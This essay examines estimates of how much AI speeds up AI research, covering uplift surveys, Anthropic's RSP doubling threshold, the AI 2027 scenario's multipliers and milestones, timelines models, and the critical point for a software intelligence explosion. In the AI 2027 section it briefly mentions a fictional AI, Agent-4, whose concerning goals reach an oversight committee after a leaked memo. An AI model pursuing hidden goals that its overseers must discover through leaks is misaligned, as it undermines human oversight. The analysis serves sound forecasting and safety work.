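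Kwa replied that longer code can't explain much of the rise in code per person from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. This seems right, but it doesn't account for code that nobody needed. On the other hand, if AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2 instead of 2.8. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5. The calculation is probably better evidence that faster coding alone hadn't given Anthropic's researchers an uplift of 5 or 10 than that the uplift was above 2.

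### Faster researchers and more researchers

An uplift of 10 could mean that each researcher works ten times as fast, or that the company has ten times as many researchers. Redwood Research calls the first serial labor acceleration and the second parallel labor acceleration, and considers the first much more useful. Research is sequential because the result of one experiment affects what to try next. Thirty researchers who run thirty experiments at once can't use the results of one to design another, and they also have to spend time coordinating.

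Kokotajlo and Lifland considered a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast but have the same chips as before, so each researcher has only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. Drawing on some small informal surveys, they guessed that this constraint would cut the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving an overall speedup of about 7 (30 × 0.22). Adding 30 times as many workers would multiply progress by only a further 3, with a range of 1.5 to 6.

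In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labor. Their guesses about how much faster AI would then improve ranged from 1.5x to 20x and averaged about 5x, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland. Five people's guesses are weak evidence for any particular number, but all were far below 900x.

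Real AI assistance is not much like either picture, because a company gets many agents that are very fast at some tasks and no help with others. A commenter on the Redwood Research post pointed out that people working at several times normal speed without AI would still write less code than ordinary people with AI, because writing it by hand would still take a lot of their time. They would put the extra time into other kinds of work. Saying that AI makes a company's staff "4x faster" is therefore a claim about how much the help is worth, not a description of how they spend their day. A company that has never worked with sped-up humans can only guess at that value.

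### From researchers to better algorithms

However fast the researchers are, they need chips to test their ideas. Redwood Research models the pace of algorithmic progress as

(researcher uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

where the second term is the growth in computing power available for experiments. If researchers work four times as fast and also have four times the compute, algorithms improve four times as fast. If only the researchers speed up, the multiplier is 4^0.55, or about 2.15. An uplift of 2.83 becomes 1.77, which is how eight times the code ends up as less than twice the progress in algorithms.

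The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labor at least somewhat plausible, which would put the multiplier for a fourfold uplift between 1.5 and 2.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 7 for staff working 30 times as fast also fits an exponent of about 0.55, but it came from informal surveys with few respondents, so the agreement is weak evidence.

### What it takes to double overall progress

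Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold at double the normal rate of progress, meaning that AI advances as much in one year as it normally would in two. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold in one year (9 × 9), not 18-fold (2 × 9).

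If compute still grows threefold in that year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81/3 = 27. That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year, so the software progress multiplier is 3, although the overall multiplier is only 2. If researchers and experiment compute matter equally, the software progress multiplier is the square root of researcher uplift, so researchers have to work 9 times as fast.

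Anthropic warns in the same footnote that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of overall progress. Under the same assumptions, researchers who are twice as productive would improve algorithms 1.41 times as fast. Half of normal progress comes from algorithms and half from compute, so overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast, the average of 1.41 and 1.

The overall figure also depends on how quickly the company buys chips. If compute stopped growing while algorithms still improved 27-fold a year, AI would advance only 1.5 times as fast as before. A company could also double its overall rate of progress without any help from AI if it could increase its compute 27-fold in a year.

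Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference to how much uplift a doubling requires:

| Exponent on researcher uplift | Algorithms supply half of normal progress | Algorithms supply two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.8x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 7.4x | 5.3x |
| 0.5 | 9x | 6.3x |
| 0.3 | 39x | 21x |

Redwood Research's preferred values, an exponent of 0.55 and a share of two-thirds, give a required uplift of 5.3. Kwa used the same exponent but estimated that an uplift of about 3.5 would reach Anthropic's threshold. At that uplift, algorithms improve twice as fast, but the threshold is about total progress, so on these assumptions his estimate is too low.

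Anthropic's own figure was much higher. In April 2026, when a staff survey put productivity uplift at about 4x, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40x. Redwood Research was very skeptical, since its preferred values imply that a 40x uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. A figure close to 40x is possible, as the bottom row of the table shows, but only if researchers matter much less than chips. Anthropic hadn't published its reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether the company believed that or didn't think its survey measured uplift in this sense.

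By November, METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in that study, worked backward from the estimate to how much faster the researchers must be working. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasoned that doubling overall progress would take algorithms improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widened this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it were uncertain. Treating labor and experiment compute as equally important, she squared those numbers and got an uplift of about 4 to 9.

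She then adjusted for ideas getting harder to find, which the formulas above leave out. A company has to put in more effort each year to keep improving at the same rate. Suppose research effort must double after every threefold gain in algorithms for the next gain to come as quickly. A company that makes one such gain a year needs twice the effort by the end of the year, which hiring and new chips can provide. A company that makes three needs eight times the effort. Hiring and chips still provide only a factor of two, so AI has to provide the remaining factor of four, on top of the uplift that first sped up progress. If the uplift stayed constant, progress would speed up at first and then gradually slow.

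Since the faster progress had already lasted several months, Cotra concluded that the uplift by then might be about 10, though she thought it could be substantially higher or lower. She compared this to putting each researcher in a time warp where ten days pass for every day outside. She doubted that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people. Her figure is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting, but the match is limited support for either number because her estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. With an exponent of 0.55 and algorithms supplying two-thirds of progress, the same doubling needs an initial uplift of only about 5.

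### Faster than what?

Every multiplier compares the present with a baseline, so different multipliers can be accurate for the same rate of progress. Suppose effective compute grew 4-fold a year in one period, 16-fold a year in the next, and 256-fold in the latest year. Since 16 is 4² and 256 is 4⁴, progress in the latest year was twice as fast as in the second period and four times as fast as in the first.

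Published figures use a wide range of baselines:

- In a 2025 survey of forecasters, METR defined a threefold acceleration as two years that bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.
- Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* compares with 2020–2024. It estimates that AI able to automate AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
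- The estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range as about 1.3x to 3x.
- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares one AI model with another. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

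The 1.8x in the last of these compares working with Fable 5 to working with Opus 4.6, not to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 times as fast.

METR's estimate for Anthropic has a milder version of the same problem. AI was already writing much of the company's code by the end of the baseline period, so the baseline probably includes some of AI's contribution, and a comparison with research done entirely without AI would give a higher number. Anthropic's policy uses something closer to that comparison. Progress has to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it ever sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. The estimate also depends on whose models go into the baseline. According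 to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's figure drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other companies.

All of these compare the present with some real period or product. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead compare a company that uses AI with an imaginary one that doesn't, at the same moment and with the same chips. This is closer to what most people want to know, which is how much of the speed is due to AI, but nobody can observe the imaginary company. Historical comparisons use real data, but a company may have sped up because it hired well or bought more chips.

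Converting from one kind of baseline to the other requires estimating how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and stressed that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. On the assumptions in Anthropic's example, with labor and experiment compute equally important, employees who were 1.7 times as productive would speed up overall progress by only about 15%.

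A multiplier that counts only AI's contribution can also miss a lot of acceleration. Kwa imagined that a company's computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x. AI's contribution to algorithmic progress would be a factor of 2, but the combined research input would be 5.1 times what it had been. (Some of the increase would go into finding ideas that had become harder to find.)

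Credit for the speedup is hardest to assign when it comes from experiment chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. For instance, if uplift and experiment compute both triple, algorithms improve three times as fast under Redwood Research's formula. The faster researchers alone would have given a factor of 1.8, and the chips alone 1.6. The chips belong in the baseline if the company would have bought them anyway, but if it bought them only because its researchers had become fast enough to use them, AI is indirectly responsible for that part of the speedup too. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid the question by giving both of their companies only the chips that past trends would have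 provided, so the effect of any extra chips doesn't count toward the multiplier.

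## The multipliers forecast in AI 2027 and its successor models

An imaginary company without AI is a convenient baseline for forecasting a speedup, though an awkward one for measuring it. If people alone would need four years to turn one kind of AI system into a better one, and AI makes the work ten times as fast, the job takes about five months. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, used this reasoning to set out a timeline for AI self-improvement. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, when its AI becomes superintelligent, and gives figures along the way for how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

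The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their medians were somewhat later. One of them, Scott Alexander, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of AI 2027 as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. If events run a little behind its schedule, that isn't much evidence against the forecasters.

### OpenBrain's schedule

AI 2027 uses the software progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it. In the comparison case without AI, researchers can still experiment on AI models and use them to generate training data, but they can't have AI write the code for an experiment or help choose which one to run. The multiplier includes the time experiments take to run, so a multiplier of 10 already accounts for waiting that AI can't eliminate.

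The multiplier is the speed of research progress relative to the speed of human researchers, so it can be very high even if the total improvement is small. AI Futures Project gives the example of a model whose training cost halves every year under human researchers. At 100x, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but only until the methods approached their limits. If human researchers would have taken five to ten years to reach those limits, AI would take 18 to 37 days.

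| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Software progress multiplier | Overall progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, good at well-specified coding | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Latest version of Agent-1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top research engineers | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 |
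| August 2027 | Further improvements | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any person at AI research | 50 | 25.5 |

The last column averages each multiplier with 1, because the scenario attributes half of normal progress to computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. (AI Futures Project rounds the March figure to roughly 2.) Overall progress reaches double its normal rate in January 2027, the same level as in Anthropic's policy. At that point people still run the research, and Agent-2 is only about as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at deciding what to study.

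### Turning human years into months

The dates after March 2027 draw on the takeoff supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland, which has four milestones. They guessed a multiplier for each milestone, and how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help or more chips.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
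|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the company's best coder | March 2027 | 5 | 15% chance of none, otherwise about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the best researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
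| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best person | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

The full definitions are stricter. A superhuman coder has to finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best human coder, and 5% of the company's computing power has to be enough to run 30 of these agents for every human researcher. The superintelligent researcher's lead over the best human researcher, measured in doublings, has to be twice the best human researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. If the best human researcher is three times as good as the median, the AI has to be nine times as good as the best.

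Going from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher would take people four years. It would take 9.6 months with the multiplier fixed at 5, and 1.9 months with it fixed at 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland had the multiplier rise from 5 to 25 along the way, by the same percentage for each equal step of progress. It reaches 7.5 after one human-year's worth of work, 11.2 after two and 16.7 after three. The four successive years of work then take about 2.0, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 months, or 4.8 months in total. The median in their simulation was lower, at 0.3 years (a bit less than four months), because the simulation includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which leaves no gap.

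In general, if people would need *H* years and the multiplier rises from *m*₁ to *m*₂, the gap takes

(*H*/*m*₁) × (1 − *m*₁/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

years. For the next gap, with *H* = 19 and a multiplier that rises from 25 to 250, this comes to 0.30 years. For the last, with *H* = 95 and a rise from 250 to 2,000, it comes to 0.16, so almost a century of human research takes two months. Both results match the medians in the supplement.

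The human-only times depend on one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would have done about ten years' worth of research by the time an AI matched the company's median researcher, and would need five more years to build one that matched the best, which multiplies the total by 1.5. They took the gap from the best researcher to the superintelligent one to be twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19 years. If the five years were ten, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19.

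### Where the multipliers came from

For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed what a company could do if coding were about 100 times as fast. It could use all its experiment chips for its most important project, because the chips would no longer sit idle while people wrote code. They guessed that this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The company could also run smaller experiments (a factor of 1.2 to 2), waste less computing power (1.2 to 2) and test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). But many copies of one AI might share the same blind spots (0.8 to 1). Combining these ranges gave 5.8, and they settled on 5, while the AI 2027 scenario uses 4.

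The same approach gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which seemed too high to them, so they relied on two other estimates. The first started with their guess of 7x for staff working 30 times as fast. They multiplied it by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the company's best researcher, and by about a half because the copies would be so alike, which gave 26. For the second, they took the average answer of 5x from the five people interviewed in 2024, doubled it to convert overall progress into software progress, and multiplied by the same 2.5, which gave 24.

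Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that these two estimates agreed so well. But both include the factor of 2.5, which is based on guesses from eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The friends' median guess was that a company with only its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only its median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that half of that gain, counted in doublings, was still available, which gives 2.5. Listing separate gains and multiplying them also produces an unbelievable 417 for another milestone, so the method isn't a very good reason to believe the 5.

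The higher multipliers are extrapolations from the same survey. The median answer for research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, was 3.25. Squaring that gives about 10, and 10 × 25 is 250. For superintelligence, AI 2027 multiplies by a further 8, which it calls a rough estimate.

The supplement's ranges are enormous. For the last gap, the 80% interval for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The simulation varied only these times and kept each milestone's multiplier fixed, so the true uncertainty about the dates is greater than its results show. In December 2025, the forecasters added a disclaimer that the work relied substantially on intuitive judgment, which they thought unavoidable with so little evidence.

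### Milestones on a smooth curve

In the calculation, a milestone is only a point at which somebody has guessed the multiplier, although the milestones resemble the old thresholds and the scenario's chapter for June 2027 is called "Self-improving AI". The formula does not change when OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder. An AI 25 times as fast as the best coder would not meet the definition of a superhuman coder, but it would speed up research almost as much as one 30 times as fast.

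The exception is the 15% chance that an AI that can do all the coding can also do all the research. The multiplier would then jump immediately from around 5 to 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this possible because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. So their forecast is mostly gradual but includes some chance of the sort of leap that Yudkowsky expected.

The characters in AI 2027 react more to events than to the speedup multiplier. Officials easily dismiss a speedup of 2x or 3x as the equivalent of good personal assistants, and the White House grasps what is happening only in August 2027, when the multiplier is 25x. The two endings diverge over whether to keep using Agent-4, a question that reaches an oversight committee in October after someone leaks a memo about the AI's goals. By then, algorithms are improving at least 50 times as fast as people could improve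 them. In the ending where the company keeps racing, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue.

### Bottlenecks and definitions

Some critics thought Amdahl's law ruled out the higher multipliers. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, such as gathering data from people, the overall speedup can't exceed 10x, and every milestone after the superhuman coder is out of reach. Kokotajlo and Lifland's general reply was that better-chosen experiments get around the limit. They also thought synthetic data would probably ease the data-gathering bottleneck.

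The general reply is a good answer to the claim of a fixed ceiling, but it means the multipliers above 25 depend almost entirely on how much better than the best people an AI could get at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it could be at least 1,000 times better, since they saw no sharp diminishing returns at the top of the human range. Their evidence was the survey of friends, what companies pay their top researchers, and conversations with people in the field. All of it concerns differences between people, so it provides little information about ability beyond the human range.

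Another objection was that the multiplier has to level off somewhere and could do so below 1,000, whereas the scenario has it reach a million by 2035. The forecasters agreed that they had no idea where it would level off, but said the story would go much the same if it did so at 1,000. They also pointed out a problem with their definition. Superintelligent AI might discover things that people alone never would, and for these the human-only time is infinite, so the multiplier is too. They suggested reading a figure like a million as an average over some fields where the speedup is 1,000 and others where it has no limit.

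The milestone definitions also include requirements that matter little to the pace of research. For example, an AI that matched every coder at a company but needed 10% of the company's chips instead of 5% wouldn't count as a superhuman coder. The forecasters later switched to a milestone called the automated coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is easier to apply because an executive could say which option the company would prefer without counting agents, but nobody can check the answer until a company has to choose.

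### The timelines model

Most of the criticism concerned the date of the superhuman coder, on which every later date depends. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated this date in two ways. The simpler method used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 80% reliability the horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025, with an estimated doubling time of 4.5 months. The other method started from a set of AI research tasks that models would soon master and added up the time needed to close each gap between those tasks and real work, such as the need to handle very large codebases or to work without feedback.

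Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about ten years on an extended version of METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Their requirements differed by a factor of about 80, but both got a median of 2027 with the simpler method. This was possible because they gave substantial weight (45% for Lifland, 40% for Jurkovic) to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, which starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028 and meets any requirement.

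| Horizon required | Months needed if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Months needed if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks of work | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years of work | 73 | 37 |

These figures leave out any speedup from AI and the model's other adjustments, but they show how much the assumed shape of the curve matters. Early 2025 data weren't enough to determine that shape. There was some reason to expect shorter doublings. The trend had been faster since 2024, though this was based on only a few models, and people don't find a two-month task much harder than a one-month task.

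In May 2025, after feedback, Lifland moved his medians from these models two years later, to 2029 and 2030, and added an analysis of how much the curve's shape mattered. His overall forecast, which allowed for mistakes in the models, had been 2030 from the start.

The code also had a bug in how it filled in multipliers before the superhuman coder milestone. Suppose the multiplier is 1.1 today and will be 8.5 at the milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5, so that halfway there the multiplier would be 1.87. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead, which gave 3.06. This made the speedup from AI much larger than they intended, and correcting it moved the model's median by about nine months.

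### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Model replaced both forecasts at the end of 2025 and pushed full automation of coding back by three to five years. Correcting modeling mistakes contributed more to this delay than anything that happened in AI during 2025. In the comparison that shows a five-year delay, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old timelines model had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, the pace would stay doubled, even though improvements get harder to find. The new model also counted experiment chips as a separate input, which added about a year. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added another, and revised estimates of the time-horizon trend accounted for most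 of the rest.

The new model was also hard to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that it has 33 parameters, and that changing only the one for how quickly doublings get easier could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters.

The forecasts soon reversed and moved earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the faster trend in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

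By August, AI Futures Project had concluded that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. It now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the calculation uses the part above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2x, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20x. The part above 1 would need 4.25 doublings to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months and put the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

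If uplift was already 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the same calculation gives only 13 months. If it was 1.04x, which Kokotajlo considered close to a lower bound, it gives 44. The growth rate is uncertain too. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. But the lower figure was a median among heavy users of its coding tool, and the higher one was a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time allows for this sort of problem and for other researchers' impression that growth was slower.

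Forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. I'd give this agreement less weight, since the same few people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before setting his uplift parameters.

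### How 2026 compared with the schedule

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. OpenAI's revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year rather than the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, had risen more slowly, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 rather than the predicted 85%. In August, the group raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%.

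The speedup multiplier did much worse in February, scoring 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was already helping when the scenario came out. Suppose they had put the multiplier at 1.2 then and expected 1.4 by the end of the year, but later decided that it had gone from 1.05 to 1.2. AI's contribution would have quadrupled, from 0.05 to 0.2, but the multiplier would be no higher than their original starting estimate.

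The scenario's multiplier is for software progress, and the scenario forecast that it would reach 1.9 by the end of 2026. Estimates of other kinds of speedup have to be converted to a software progress multiplier for comparison. The table first calculates researcher uplift with the Cobb-Douglas formula, assuming coding took half of research time before AI, then raises that uplift to Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55. For example, coding 4 times as fast gives an uplift of 4^0.5 = 2 and a software progress multiplier of 2^0.55, or about 1.5.

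| Estimate | What sped up | As a software progress multiplier | In the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey cited in February: 2x | Coding | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April: 4x | Coding, or all of an employee's work | 1.5 or 2.1 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, cited in August: 1.7x | Research labor | 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| AI's share of METR's November estimate for Anthropic: 1.7x | Overall progress | 2 to 2.4 | 1.9 |

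The 2x in the February grading looks as if it had already reached the year-end figure, but after conversion it was well behind schedule. Greenblatt's estimate was behind too, while METR's puts Anthropic at or slightly ahead of the scenario's pace. (The range in the last row depends on whether algorithms supply two-thirds of normal progress or half.)

Some of the change between August and November was probably real, since Anthropic's models improved during those months. But the August figure was one researcher's judgment of how much AI helped with labor, whereas METR worked from the company's internal data on overall progress. METR's range of 1.3x to 3x is also wide. If AI gets the same share of the credit at each end, the software progress multiplier could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.8. The scenario reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3.8 in early 2027.

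## Whether a gradual speedup has a critical point

The multiplier in AI 2027 rises smoothly through every milestone, but a quantity that changes smoothly can still have one value that matters far more than its neighbors. Nuclear reactors, an example from Yudkowsky's argument with Christiano, have such a value. A reactor's multiplication factor, *k*, is the size of each generation of neutrons relative to the one before. Operators raise *k* gradually by withdrawing control rods, and the fuel behaves no differently as *k* goes from 0.99 to 1.01. But a chain reaction dies away by itself when *k* is below 1 and grows until something stops it when *k* is above 1.

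Yudkowsky had already applied this idea to AI in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where the main question is how much further improvement an AI gets from using each improvement to look for more. The critical point is the level of feedback at which each improvement makes the next one come sooner without added human effort or computing power. Good and Bostrom defined their thresholds by what the machine could do or how much of the work it did. The critical point also depends on how hard the remaining improvements are to find, so an AI could do all AI research far better than people and still be below it.

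### Doublings that speed up or slow down

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reduces the question to one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software means everything that makes AI better apart from the chips. It doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or gets some other improvement that is equally useful for research. Cumulative effort is all the work ever put into the field, not the work per month.

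Suppose a field has already had 100 researcher-years of work and *r* is 1. Making the software twice as good takes another 100 researcher-years, the next doubling takes 200, and the one after that takes 400. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good also does twice as much research per month. Every doubling therefore takes the same time, because the research needed and the rate of research both double.

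For other values of *r*, one doubling of software takes 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. Since the AI doing the work is twice as productive, the time changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the one before and takes 0.89 times as long, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much work and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

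| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Doublings after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 2.6 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 1 | Same length | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.4 | 9.2 | No limit after 9.2 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | No limit after 2.7 months | No limit | No limit |

After three months, the paths for 0.8 and 1.2 are less than one doubling apart, which would be hard to detect in real data. After a year they are far apart. A loop below the critical point can still be fast. Eth and Davidson calculated that with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They thought this was roughly comparable to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which came partly from more and better chips.

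The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden dropped this assumption in Forethought's later study of how large an explosion could be. They multiplied the exponent by *p*, which allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and for research needing chips as well as labor. Their median assumptions make *p* equal to 0.3. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.89. The critical point is still *r* = 1, but progress on either side of it changes pace much more gradually.

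No real technology improves without limit, so *r* has to fall eventually. Davidson and Houlden modelled *r* as falling by the same amount with each doubling until it reached zero at the best software a given set of chips could run. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of those doublings. In their median case, progress speeds up until training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten, and then starts to slow.

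### Estimates of *r*

One can estimate *r* while people are still doing the research, by comparing how fast software improves with how fast cumulative research effort grows. If algorithms double in efficiency every 10 months and cumulative effort doubles every 14 months, *r* is 14/10 = 1.4.

The best data available is the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists Epoch AI's results for other kinds of software, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, which are the lowest, an intermediate and the highest values. Eth and Davidson thought a reasonable range for AI software was 0.5 to 2, after allowing for a fixed supply of chips.

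Davidson and Houlden started from the 1.4 and made five adjustments:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition training, with no adjustment | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompts and other improvements after training | 4 |
| No growth in chips for experiments | 3 |
| No larger clusters on which to find new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
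| Returns get worse before AI research is fully automated | 1.2 |

The final 1.2 is above the critical point, but only because of judgments that could easily have been different. For example, Davidson and Houlden doubled *r* in the first adjustment, where small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With everything else the same, a factor of 1.7 would make the final figure almost exactly 1, and 2.5 would make it about 1.5.

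They gave the starting value of *r* a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 58% chance that it starts above 1. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50%. Both figures leave out regulation and other efforts to slow progress. Both also extrapolate from returns in a period when people did the research and got more chips every year. Nobody has data on the relevant case, in which AI does the research with the chips it already has.

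The critical point also depends on what the loop includes. AI could design better chips, and robots could eventually build the factories that make them. Davidson and colleagues say the values of *r* for the parts of a loop add up, so software at 0.8 and chip design at 0.5 would give 1.3. They thought acceleration was about 75% likely with chip design included, and about 90% likely with chip production as well. But building factories takes much longer than writing software, so these wider loops would give people more time to react.

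### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

A single value of *r* doesn't capture what happens when AI labor multiplies but the number of chips doesn't. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that if ideas and experiments are complements, meaning that more of one is little use without more of the other, a software-driven acceleration can last only until chips limit it. Epoch knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter" for AI research, but this complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy.

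The parameter σ measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose labor and experiment compute start out equally important. With the same chips and unlimited labor, research could go at most twice as fast if σ is 0.5, 16 times as fast if it is 0.8, and 512 times as fast if it is 0.9. There is no limit if σ is 1 or more. Near the limit, better software adds almost no research output, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress then slows, even if it started well above the critical point.

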